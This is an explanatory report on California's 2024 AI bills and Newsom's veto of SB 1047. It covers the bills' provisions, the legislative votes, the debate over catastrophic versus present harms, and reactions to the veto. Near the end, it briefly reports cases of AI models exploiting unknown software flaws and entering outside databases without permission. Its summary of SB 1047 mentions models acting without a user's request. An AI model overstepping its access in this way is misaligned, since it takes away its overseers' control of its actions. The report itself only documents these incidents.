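# Newsom's 2024 AI decisions: signing bills on present harms and vetoing SB 1047 on frontier risk

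## What the signed bills and SB 1047 set out to do

In September 2024, California governor Gavin Newsom signed 18 bills on artificial intelligence, most of which dealt with one particular use of AI, such as faked sexual images or faked election material. On September 29 he vetoed the most contested bill, SB 1047, which would have required the developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophes. California's AI policy matters well beyond the state because so much of the industry is there. In *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), the governor's office counted 32 of the world's 50 leading generative AI companies in California. Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video.

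Observers often sorted the bills by the kind of danger they addressed. Present harms are those AI was already causing in 2024: sexual deepfakes (realistic fakes of real people), election deception, and discrimination by automated systems. Frontier risk is the risk that a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) causes or enables a catastrophe, such as a biological weapons attack or a massive cyberattack.

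Both houses of the California legislature, the Senate and the Assembly, have to pass a bill in the same form, so if the second house amends it, the first has to vote again. The governor can then sign the bill, veto it or let it become law without a signature, according to AP's *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models*. The law firm Pillsbury gave September 30 as the deadline for acting on the 2024 bills. Each AI bill had its own author, number ("SB" for a Senate bill, "AB" for an Assembly bill) and votes, so Newsom could sign or veto each one separately.

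### SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act on February 7, 2024. Lawmakers amended it ten times before it reached the governor. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces the final text, which applied only to "covered models". These were models whose training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million of computing at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model (trained it further on new data) became responsible for the result if the extra training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

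The two conditions coincide when computing costs one dollar per 10^18 operations. When computing is cheaper than that, the dollar figure is the stricter test, and a model needs more than 10^26 operations to meet it. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency could have reset the operation counts every year, but it could not have lowered the dollar figures, which would only have risen with inflation. A cheap model that turned out to be dangerous would therefore have stayed outside the bill's main duties, whatever operation count the agency set.

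What developers had to guard against was "critical harm", and the definition set a very high bar. It covered:

- a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties;
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, carried out by the model or with its precise instructions, that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage;
- the same scale of death or damage from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
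- other harms of comparable gravity.

SB 1047's definition of critical harm excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm to which the developer's model did not materially contribute. A deepfake that ruins someone's life would fall far outside this definition.

Under SB 1047, a developer's duties began before training. The developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, and write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test for critical harm and when it would shut the model down. It had to publish that protocol with sensitive parts redacted. It also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which the press called a kill switch, by stopping the training and every copy of the model that it controlled. The developer could not shut down copies that other people had downloaded, and the bill gave state officials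 no way to shut down a model directly.

Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model or use it for much beyond training and evaluation. From 2026 an independent auditor would check compliance each year, and a senior executive would sign an annual statement to the state attorney general. Developers had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. Incidents included the theft or escape of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and a model acting on its own without a user's request, if either demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Developers could not silence or punish employees who took concerns about such risks to the state, even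 if the model in question was too small to be covered by the bill.

The attorney general would enforce SB 1047 by suing for damages, a court order or civil penalties. Penalties could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, or roughly $10 million and $30 million for a model just over the threshold. A court deciding whether a developer had taken "reasonable care" would consider the quality of its protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models.

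Earlier versions of SB 1047 were tougher. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written by Nathan Calvin for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a sponsor of the bill, describes what Wiener changed in August. Wiener dropped the penalty of perjury for false certifications and the Frontier Model Division, a proposed new regulator. Most of the division's important work went to the Government Operations Agency, under a nine-member board. Developers had to take reasonable care, the usual standard in American injury law, instead of giving "reasonable assurance" of safety. The attorney general could seek civil penalties from a developer only when a violation had caused harm or created an imminent threat. Wiener also removed a rule requiring uniform prices and the explicit mention of shutdown or deletion as court remedies. He added the $10 million floor for fine-tuning mainly to reassure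 people who build on open models.

Calvin had an interest in presenting the changes as sensible compromise, but the official digests reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) confirm the main ones. They also show that the August amendments tightened the bill in one respect, by moving the start of mandatory audits from 2028 to 2026. Ari Kagan, an AI entrepreneur and cosponsor of the bill, told CalMatters (2024) that losing the Frontier Model Division weakened the bill, but he still supported it.

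The Senate had passed the bill 32–1 on May 21. The Assembly passed the amended version 48–16 on August 28, and the Senate accepted the changes 30–9 the next day, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The official record, the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024), also lists 48 members in favor and 16 against. Fortune (2024) reported the Assembly vote as 41–9 on the day, probably from an early tally, while CalMatters gave 48–15 and Wiener's office announced 49–15.

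The same journal records no votes against two bills on present harms that the Assembly passed within that hour: SB 926, on sexual deepfakes (75–0), and SB 942, on labeling AI content (73–0). Still, the vote on SB 1047 did not split members by whether they cared about present harms or catastrophes. Marc Berman, Gail Pellerin, Ash Kalra and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who between them wrote the main bills on election deepfakes and digital replicas, all voted for SB 1047, while Jacqui Irwin, who wrote the bill on training data, voted against it.

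### The signed bills

Newsom's office said he had signed 17 AI bills in the preceding 30 days, but it listed 18. Warrington Parker of the law firm Crowell & Moring also counted 18 for the year, so this report uses that number. A few of the bills don't regulate harms. For example, AB 2885 gives California law a single definition of AI, and SB 896 mostly concerns the state's own use of AI and its study of threats to infrastructure. Most of the others are harm-specific bills, which regulate a named use or effect of AI regardless of the model's size.

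AB 2013, one of two laws about openness, applies to anyone who builds or substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use in California. By January 1, 2026, and again before each new release, the developer must post a description of the training data on its website. The text, as given in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), lists twelve items, including where the datasets came from or who owns them, whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether it used synthetic data. Systems built solely for security or for flying aircraft are exempt, as are defense systems available only to federal bodies. The law requires only a "high-level summary", which it doesn't define, as Parker pointed out. It also has no compliance mechanism of its own, so how much anyone learns from these pages depends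 a good deal on the developers.

SB 942, the California AI Transparency Act, covers providers whose generative systems have more than a million monthly visitors or users. It applies to images, video and audio but not text. According to AGORA's *California AI Transparency Act (2024)* (2024), a provider must put a hidden mark in what its system creates, recording the provider's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. It must also offer users an optional visible label and supply a free tool that lets anyone check whether content came from its system. Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty, and each day counts as a new violation. The original start date was January 1, 2026, but a later analysis by the California State Assembly gives August 2, 2026.

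The election laws cover both the people who spread deceptive content and the platforms that host it. AB 2839 bars people and campaign committees from knowingly distributing election material with deceptive AI-generated or manipulated content, and extends the ban from 60 days before an election to 120. AB 2655 applies to online platforms with more than a million California users. They must block some deceptive election content, label some of the rest, and give residents a way to report content the platforms missed. Once someone reports a fake of a candidate in the 120 days before an election, the platform has 72 hours to remove it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Signed Defending Democracy from Deepfake Deception Act of 2024 (AB 2655)* (2024). Candidates, officials and prosecutors can sue to make a platform comply. The law exempts satire, parody, and news outlets that meet certain conditions,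 according to the official digest reproduced by CalMatters (2024). Free-speech advocates still objected. Aaron Terr, in *FIRE statement on California's Defending Democracy from Deepfake Deception Act*, called the law unconstitutional and objected, among other things, that platforms would have to answer every complaint within 36 hours. A third law, AB 2355, requires political committees to disclose the use of AI in their advertisements.

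The bills on sexual deepfakes are divided in a similar way. SB 926 makes it a crime to create and distribute a sexually explicit fake of an identifiable person if a reasonable person would believe the image is real, the distributor knows or has reason to know that it will cause serious emotional distress, and the victim suffers that distress. SB 981 requires social media platforms to remove such images and to provide a way to report them. AB 1831 and SB 1381 extend existing child pornography law to material made or altered with AI.

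Two of the signed bills protect performers. AB 2602 makes a contract clause allowing a digital replica of a living person's voice or likeness unenforceable if the clause lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and the person had neither a lawyer nor a union in the negotiation. AB 1836 forbids making or distributing a digital replica of a deceased personality in a film or sound recording without prior consent, with some exceptions. In health care, AB 3030 requires certain providers to disclose when AI wrote a message about a patient's clinical information, and SB 1120 limits how insurers use AI to decide on treatment. In education, AB 2876 takes a step toward adding AI literacy to the school curriculum, and SB 1288 sets up a working group on AI in schools.

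### One image generator under all of these laws

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model that also makes images, using 2 × 10^26 operations at a cost of $150 million, and five million people use the model each month. AB 2013 requires the company to describe its training data, and SB 942 requires it to mark its images and offer a detection tool. SB 1047 would also have required a safety protocol and a way to shut the model down before training began, tests for critical harm before release, and yearly audits afterwards. These requirements would have applied regardless of how customers used the model, even if they only made something as harmless as birthday cards, and Newsom objected to this disregard for use in his veto message. If the company had instead spent $20 million on a smaller model, SB 1047 would not have applied, but AB 2013 and SB 942 still would.

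A user who makes a fake nude of a colleague and posts it commits a crime under SB 926 if the colleague suffers serious distress and the user should have foreseen it. AB 2839 applies if the fake picture instead shows a candidate taking a bribe and the user knowingly spreads it as election material a month before the vote. AB 1836 covers a user who puts a dead actor into a new film without consent. AB 2602 would matter only if the user were someone like a studio relying on a contract with a living actor. None of these laws depends on which model made the picture or how much it cost to train. SB 942 does little to stop these uses because the user can decline the visible label, although the hidden mark stays in the file for anyone who checks.

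SB 981 requires platforms that host images to provide a way to report fake nudes and to remove them. AB 2655 requires platforms with more than a million users in California to act on fake images of candidates. SB 942 does not require platforms to check for the hidden mark in AI-generated images. SB 1047 would have imposed duties on a platform only if it also trained frontier models or rented out the computers for training them.

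Of the three, only the developer would thus have had duties under both kinds of law, and those duties hardly overlap. SB 1047 specified that its duties would apply in addition to those under other laws, so the company could have had to publish the data summary, embed the hidden marks and run the catastrophe tests.

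## The argument over hypothetical and demonstrable risks, August to mid-September 2024

Newsom could have signed both kinds of law, since they put separate duties on developers. But over the summer, opponents of SB 1047 argued that lawmakers were worrying about the wrong dangers. In July, Fortune (2024) quoted a critic who wanted to talk instead about autonomous weapons, self-driving cars and scammers who clone a mother's voice. The argument gained political weight on August 7, when Representative Zoe Lofgren of San Jose made it in a letter to Wiener. Lofgren was the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, which has jurisdiction over AI, and she rarely gave the California legislature her views on its bills.

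### Lofgren's letter

Lofgren began the letter (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024) by saying that developers did not yet have standardized tests they could use to determine with confidence whether a model might cause a critical harm. She read SB 1047 as nevertheless requiring developers to follow guidance from industry and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, and tying their liability to that guidance before it existed.

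She saw "little scientific evidence" that advanced models led to mass casualties or harmful weapons, but "ample evidence" of discrimination and misinformation, which were already a problem in Californian communities. She also listed nonconsensual deepfakes, environmental damage and lost jobs among the neglected harms. She concluded that the bill was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and doubted it would do much about the harms Californians faced.

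Lofgren's two claims need different support. If scientists knew too little about catastrophic risk to legislate on it, that would count against SB 1047 even if AI had never harmed anyone. The ample evidence of other harms counts against the bill only if passing it made those harms harder to deal with, and Lofgren didn't explain why it would. "Existential" was the wrong word, because it normally refers to threats to humanity's survival, and a critical harm under the bill could be far smaller. The paper she cited for the lack of evidence, by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, was about openly available models, not frontier models in general.

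Lofgren's other objections didn't depend on a comparison with present harms. She expected developers to stop releasing open-source models, which anyone can download and build on, if the law held them liable for what other people did with the models. She thought no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that its developer could switch off at any time. A federal agency had recommended in July that the government monitor open models but not restrict them for now. She also feared that companies would incorporate elsewhere or keep their models out of California, as Meta had recently kept one out of Europe. She supported the bill's protections for whistleblowers and its plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster.

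Two days later, CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, quoted her contrast between hypothetical and demonstrable risks in arguing against the bill.

### Wiener's reply

Wiener answered on August 11 that SB 1047 dealt with tangible dangers to national security and public safety, not "Terminator" scenarios. His examples included a model that helps someone create a new pathogen or shut down the power grid. He noted that President Biden's executive order on AI covered the same kinds of risk, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had both named chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a potential threat from their models. He also cited an expert who had tested whether AI tools could help with biological weapons and had seen them go from useless to quite good within a year.

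All of this was expert judgment and warning, so it didn't meet Lofgren's standard of demonstrated harm, but no law meant to prevent a first catastrophe could. Her point about missing tests was harder to answer. Wiener replied that NIST had published a detailed draft in July on managing misuse, and that the largest developers had already promised such precautions to the White House and at a meeting in Seoul. He argued that lawmakers would never legislate if they waited until the standards were completely clear.

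Wiener also suggested that Lofgren had misunderstood how Sacramento works. Congress often combines several proposals on one topic into a single package, while California's legislature usually weighs each bill separately and rarely expects one to solve a whole problem. Lawmakers had started the session with more than 50 AI-related bills, and about 30 were still moving through the legislature. He named nine of them, on discrimination, deepfakes and misinformation, and said he had supported his colleagues' work on these problems. He added that some of the companies fighting SB 1047 also opposed some or all of those bills.

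He answered her remaining objections more briefly. He reminded her that the shutdown duty would not apply to copies a developer had released. That answer doesn't cover businesses that rent access to a model the developer still runs, although a developer could already cut those customers off without any law. He also said a company could not escape the bill by moving away, since it applied to anyone doing business in California.

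### What happened to the nine bills

Wiener's nine bills are a good test of whether SB 1047 crowded out work on present harms. Newsom signed five of them (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2024): AB 1836 on replicas of dead performers, AB 2355, AB 2655 and AB 2839 on election material, and SB 942 on marking AI content. The other four failed in the legislature.

For three of those four, lawmakers passed another bill on much the same subject. On August 15, committees held back AB 1856, on intimate deepfakes, and SB 933, on AI-generated sexual images of children (CalMatters, *AB 1856*, 2024; CalMatters, *SB 933*, 2024). SB 926 and AB 1831 covered those subjects and became law. AB 3211, on labeling AI content, ran out of time on August 31 even though Adobe, Microsoft and OpenAI supported it. Bloomberg Law's *Comprehensive AI Watermarking Legislation Passed in California* (2024) described it as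 similar to SB 942, which passed.

The fourth was AB 2930, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, and nothing replaced it. It covered automated systems that make or heavily influence important decisions about people. Companies that built or used such a system would have had to assess its impact before its first use and every year after that. If the assessment found a reasonable risk of unlawful discrimination, they could not have used or supplied the system until they reduced that risk. Affected people would have received notice and a chance to correct their data, and some could have asked for a different process. Courts could have imposed a penalty of $25,000 for each violation involving discrimination, according to CalMatters' *AB 2930* (2024).

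Amendments on August 15 limited AB 2930 to employment, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The bill had previously also covered housing, education, health care, financial services, criminal justice and several other fields. State agencies were already drafting rules on discrimination in hiring, so the narrower bill had less to add. Bauer-Kahan dropped it and said she would bring a stronger one the next year. Bloomberg Law's *AI Anti-Discrimination Job Bill Dropped by California Lawmakers* (2024) reports that it went to the inactive file about 15 minutes before the legislature adjourned.

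Lofgren was right that discrimination needed attention, and the legislature did fail to deal with it that year, but there is little sign that SB 1047 was the reason. KQED linked Bauer-Kahan's decision to the Senate Appropriations Committee's cuts and described heavy lobbying against AB 2930. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI opposed the bill, as did nearly 100 companies from other industries, including the drugmaker Pfizer and the dating app Bumble.

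That supports Wiener's remark about companies that opposed both kinds of bill, at least for Google, Meta and OpenAI. Microsoft said it had no position on SB 1047. But the companies didn't oppose every bill, as the support for AB 3211 shows. Like SB 1047, AB 2930 would have required companies to hold back a system that failed its assessment. Most of the harm-specific bills that passed required much less.

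### The wider line-up

On August 15, eight Democratic members of Congress from California, including Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, asked Newsom to veto SB 1047 if it passed. Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* shows that they admitted their letter was an unusual step. They repeated Lofgren's contrast but listed "extreme misuse scenarios" alongside existential risks, which described the bill more accurately.

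Four days later, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to the speaker of the state Assembly. They welcomed the August amendments but still objected that the bill focused on "speculative" misuse when scams and nonconsensual pornography were demonstrable harms. This time they also argued that SB 1047 would do little about weapons even if the danger was real, because someone could release a modified model in another state and Californians could download it. They preferred federal controls on the physical tools needed to make such weapons. This second objection is more serious than the complaint about priorities because it would hold even if everyone agreed about the risk. It is weaker for the original developers of frontier models, whom the bill would have covered wherever they were based if they did business in California.

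Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House, called SB 1047 "well-intentioned but ill informed". She wanted California to lead on AI while protecting consumers, data and intellectual property, but thought the bill was "more harmful than helpful" to that goal, according to Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024).

Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor and AI investor, complained in KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote* that the bill regulated "hypothetical risks of the technology rather than concrete risks of actual applications". He mixed two distinctions, whether a risk is hypothetical or proven and whether a law regulates a technology or its uses. A law against using AI to build a biological weapon, for example, would regulate a use even though nobody had done it yet.

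The R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), a letter from eight think tanks and business groups, came closer to treating the bills as alternatives. The coalition called the harms SB 1047 targeted "entirely theoretical" because nobody had used a general-purpose model to cause mass casualties. It wanted the law to punish people who misuse AI, and noted that the legislature had advanced several bills that would do so. But punishment after the fact is poorly suited to mass casualties because it can't undo them.

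The supporters' best-known statement, *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), dates from the same day as Lofgren's first letter. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI, signed it with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig. They called SB 1047 the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. They conceded that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but considered them probable and serious enough to justify safety tests, and thought some could arise within years. They also argued that if the risks really were science fiction, companies should not mind being accountable for them. This argument works better for liability than for the rest of the bill, since a company would have to pay for tests and audits even if its models were harmless. Ng emphasized such costs for startups,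 though the $100 million threshold would have exempted nearly all of them.

Lessig (2024) answered the members of Congress separately in *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill*, comparing their argument to rejecting a wildfire bill because it ignored floods. He also disputed Lofgren's account of the bill's standards, saying that developers had to consider guidance from bodies such as NIST but did not have to follow it. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth group that cosponsored SB 1047, agreed that the bill did nothing about deepfakes or misinformation. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Gandhi called the choice between short-term and long-term risks a "false dichotomy" and noted that the group also worked on pornographic deepfakes.

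People who worked on present harms were themselves divided. Alex Hanna, head of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by former members of Google's ethical AI team, thought lawmakers had paid too much attention to existential risk and too little to specific forms of discrimination. Hanna would rather they had considered a ban on facial recognition in criminal investigations, and told KQED that SB 1047 "got the most noise for God knows what reason". The fate of the nine bills can't settle whether SB 1047 got too much attention, because a bill can take up advocates' and reporters' time without reducing another bill's votes.

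Some groups concerned about AI's present harms also favored SB 1047, which addressed catastrophic ones. Samantha Gordon of TechEquity, which had lobbied for AB 2930, saw "gaping holes" where rules on discrimination and transparency should have been, but she called the passage of SB 1047 important progress. The National Organization for Women (2024) wrote in support of the bill. A fellow at the Center for AI and Digital Policy and the president of the National Association of Voice Actors, in a letter published by NAVA (2024), thanked Newsom for signing a law against election deepfakes and asked him to sign both AB 2013, on training data, and SB 1047. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA backed SB 1047 as well as the two bills on digital replicas.

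### Newsom at Dreamforce

Newsom had not committed to signing or vetoing SB 1047 when he appeared on September 17 at Dreamforce, the San Francisco conference of the software company Salesforce. Backstage, he listened to two AI leaders argue over whether he should sign the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). He then went on stage with Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive and the godfather of Newsom's oldest child, and signed several bills against deceptive deepfakes.

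Newsom told the audience that he was weighing which risks of AI were demonstrable and which were hypothetical, the contrast that the eight members of Congress had put to him a month earlier. He called some of the other AI bills "more surgical" than SB 1047, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024). But he talked at least as much about the industry. He said that California dominated AI, that he didn't want to lose that, and that signing the wrong bills over a few years could seriously damage the state's competitiveness. *California Governor's desk overflows with AI bills as state leads the charge* (Lazzaro, 2024) quotes him more fully on the "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community" that worried him.

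That worry, like Lofgren's objections about open models and departing companies, would apply no matter how strong the evidence of catastrophic risk became. Newsom did not dismiss the risk either. He spoke of a "deep sense of responsibility to address some of those more extreme concerns", which he said even the technology's biggest promoters shared, and called the balance "a difficult place to land".

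## The veto message of September 29, 2024, and the reactions to it

Newsom returned SB 1047 to the Senate unsigned on Sunday, September 29, 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) called the bill well-intentioned but argued that it covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of the setting in which people used a model. He also objected that it imposed strict standards on even the simplest things a large model did, and that it was not based on an empirical study of where AI capabilities were heading.

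Newsom's complaint about small models implies that the bill covered too little, while his complaint about simple functions implies that it covered too much. Wiener immediately noticed this conflict and summarized Newsom's criticism as "the bill doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far" in a statement included in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. The two complaints are compatible if Newsom wanted a law based on how AI is used rather than on the size of the model. Such a law would cover a small model used to decide which patients a hospital treats first, but not a large model used to answer questions about parcel deliveries.

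### Small models and the compute threshold

Newsom warned that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security". Ashwinee Panda, an AI researcher, called the message "remarkably prescient" because developers can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a process called distillation, and get much of the large model's ability for far less money.

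But if a bill covers too few models, it makes more sense to widen it than to leave the largest models without any rules. The journalist Kelsey Piper pointed out that a high threshold keeps barriers low for startups. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who answered the message line by line and collected many of these reactions, thought Newsom obviously wouldn't have been more likely to sign a bill with a lower threshold. Twelve days earlier, at Dreamforce, Newsom had worried about the bill's chilling effect on open-source developers.

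Later evidence has given Newsom's argument more support. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan attributed this to rapid progress in algorithms and argued that the amount of computing is no longer an adequate measure of what a model can do.

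SB 1047 applied only above 10^26 operations, so most of these models would have been exempt from its main duties. But they are general-purpose models from one of the leading companies, not the "smaller, specialized models" that Newsom had in mind. Kaplan's figures are therefore evidence against the compute threshold, but they don't show that small, specialized models are dangerous. In a forum discussion, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov noted that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10^26 operations. If they did, SB 1047 would have missed most of the company's models but still covered the ones that most worried the bill's supporters.

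The Government Operations Agency's yearly updates would have partly remedied this. According to the text in AGORA, the agency had to set new operation counts to fit models posing a "significant risk" of critical harm, considering how much computing had gone into models already identified as dangerous, the thresholds in federal rules, and advice from academics, companies and open-source developers. But the original figure would still have applied to everything released in 2026.

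The bigger problem was the fixed $100 million floor. At one dollar per 10^18 operations, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would cost $50 million, so the bill would not have covered it even if the agency had lowered the compute threshold to 10^25. As computing got cheaper, the model's cost would fall further below the floor. The legislature would probably have had to amend the law to cover the models Kaplan described.

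Lowering the threshold also has drawbacks. In November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed threshold of 10^25 operations because it could burden smaller developers and give richer laboratories an edge. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks put leading models at roughly 10^27 operations, at least ten times the figure Kaplan gave for most of Anthropic's models. Regulators who rely on outside estimates of computing could easily set the wrong threshold.

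Newsom does not seem to have found the 10^26 threshold unacceptable, since he signed SB 53 with the same threshold a year later. According to the National Law Review, a state department can only recommend changes to the definitions in that law.

### High-risk settings and basic functions

Newsom's second argument was that SB 1047 did not consider whether a system worked in a "high-risk" environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. The risk of discrimination depends mostly on where a system is used, so a model that ranks job applicants needs rules that a model for writing poems doesn't. AB 2930, which the legislature had dropped a month earlier, based its rules on how a system was used.

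Rules on how AI is used can bind hospitals and employers, which are easy to find and mostly obey the law. They work much less well for the critical harms SB 1047 was written to address, because the dangerous users are hard to find and unlikely to comply. Someone who wants help with a pathogen can use an ordinary chatbot at home, and a thief who steals a model's weights won't tell anyone where he plans to run them. Mowshowitz argued that people will put a capable general model to any use it can serve, and that nobody can enforce limits on use once the developer has published the weights.

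People who preferred to regulate how AI is used had a slogan, "safety is not a model property". They were partly right, because the same advice on growing a virus can help a vaccine laboratory or an attacker. But only the developer can test a model before anyone else has it.

The third argument was that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system. This is misleading, because SB 1047's duties concerned the risk that a model would cause or enable critical harm, and the developer would not have had to repeat the tests for each function. A shop that used the model to answer customers' emails would have had no duties under the bill. Mowshowitz slightly overstated the opposite case when he wrote that a developer would be "in the clear" once a model was safe to release, because the yearly audits and incident reports would have continued.

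Newsom's objection is stronger for a large model that does only one thing. The developer of a $150 million weather-forecasting model, for example, would have had to write a safety protocol and hire an auditor, even though the model could hardly help anyone build a weapon. The bill had no exemption for such models, but a short amendment could have added one.

Rules on how AI is used might also have been more burdensome than SB 1047. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had opposed the bill, cited an executive order that required anyone seeking a state contract to document all their uses of generative AI, which he called "no way to run a civilized economy". Such rules would apply to many small companies that SB 1047 did not cover. Nancy Pelosi thanked Newsom for helping "small entrepreneurs and academia – not big tech", although he had faulted the bill for not covering smaller models.

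### The demand for evidence

Finally, Newsom argued that California should not settle for a law "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis", meaning a study of what AI systems can do and how quickly that is changing. Wiener replied that leading AI experts had helped write the bill and that any suggestion it lacked an empirical basis was "patently absurd". This was a weak reply, because experts can write a bill without empirical evidence.

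Newsom cited the guidance that the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, was preparing on national security risks as an example of the evidence-based work he wanted. But SB 1047 would have required developers to consider that institute's guidance, and California's own guidance and audit rules would have had to be consistent with it. The bill would also have produced evidence through test records, audits and incident reports, which no US law required from developers at the time.

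Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and one of the experts Newsom chose that day, later defended a similar idea. He and 12 others wrote the report in GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026). The report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench bad policies, and those that wait may leave society exposed. *Trust but Verify* presents SB 53 as a way out because it makes companies disclose evidence that can inform later laws. It also says that risks once considered hypothetical are now "serious, documented concerns", and mentions models that exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission.

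None of that was known in September 2024, so it can't show that Newsom misread the evidence he had. It does suggest that SB 1047's reporting requirements didn't need to wait for a study. But the ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk would have required someone to judge how much risk is unreasonable, and Newsom could fairly want more evidence before the state did that.

### What Newsom conceded, and what he did the same day

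In the message, Newsom was less dismissive of catastrophic risk than his remarks at Dreamforce might have suggested, and he never called it hypothetical. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and wrote that developers should have safety protocols and that bad actors should face severe consequences. He rejected the view that the state has no role in addressing national security risks, and wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

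Newsom contrasted SB 1047 with the bills he had signed, which dealt with "specific, known risks", but known and catastrophic risks overlapped more than this contrast implies. His own list of current risks included threats to critical infrastructure, and SB 1047 listed cyberattacks on critical infrastructure among its critical harms.

Newsom raised no objection in the message to the bill's kill switch, audits, penalties or whistleblower protections. He mentioned innovation twice but said nothing about open-source developers or about companies leaving the state, which had bothered him at Dreamforce. He also didn't say what evidence would persuade him to sign a similar bill.

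On the same day, Newsom signed SB 896, by Senator Bill Dodd, which requires California's Office of Emergency Services to analyze how generative AI could threaten critical infrastructure, including through events that cause mass casualties, and to give the legislature a summary. The agency was already studying energy infrastructure with frontier AI companies. Newsom told the agency to study water next and then communications, according to the governor's office. SB 896 addresses some of the same dangers as SB 1047, but it assigns the work to the state and requires nothing of developers before they release a model.

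Newsom also asked three academics to help develop "workable guardrails" and do the trajectory analysis he found missing from the bill. They were Cuéllar, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. Cuéllar spoke of enormous benefits and "real risks that require sustained, careful judgment". Li was the contentious choice. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) noted that she had written an article against SB 1047 and that her AI startup, World Labs, had raised $230 million. Wiener said he looked forward to working with the group, whose report later helped shape SB 53.

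### Relief at the veto

Supporters of the veto gave two reasons, one of which concerned evidence. In House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), Lofgren repeated the view from her August letter that a framework for AI risk should rest on "empirical data". She added that the federal government should handle the issue, a position that is hard to reconcile with the veto message's defense of California's right to act alone.

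The other reason was economic. Jennifer Barrera, the president of CalChamber, said SB 1047 would have "stifled AI innovation" and put California's place as the industry's hub at "tremendous risk". She also said that efforts to promote AI safety were critical, and she wanted new rules to follow national standards.

Mowshowitz tried to check the economic claim against share prices. On September 17, the day of Newsom's Dreamforce remarks, the odds of the bill becoming law fell from 46 to 20 percent on the betting site Polymarket. He saw no substantial movement in the shares of companies such as Nvidia and Google that day or on the Monday after the veto. He concluded that investors did not expect the bill to do much damage.

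This is decent evidence that the bill would not have been a disaster for the industry, but it doesn't rule out smaller harms. If the bill would have cut a company's value by 2 percent, a 26-point fall in the bill's odds of becoming law should raise the company's share price by about half a percent, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary daily movement. Share prices are also little evidence of the effect on startups and open-source projects, the groups Newsom had said he was worried about.

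### Alarm about catastrophic risk

The bill's supporters thought Newsom had dealt with the lesser dangers and left the most serious one without binding rules. Wiener said that companies building extremely powerful technology now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", and that voluntary commitments "rarely work out well for the public". Nathan Calvin, of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, called the veto a "dangerous gamble with the public's safety".

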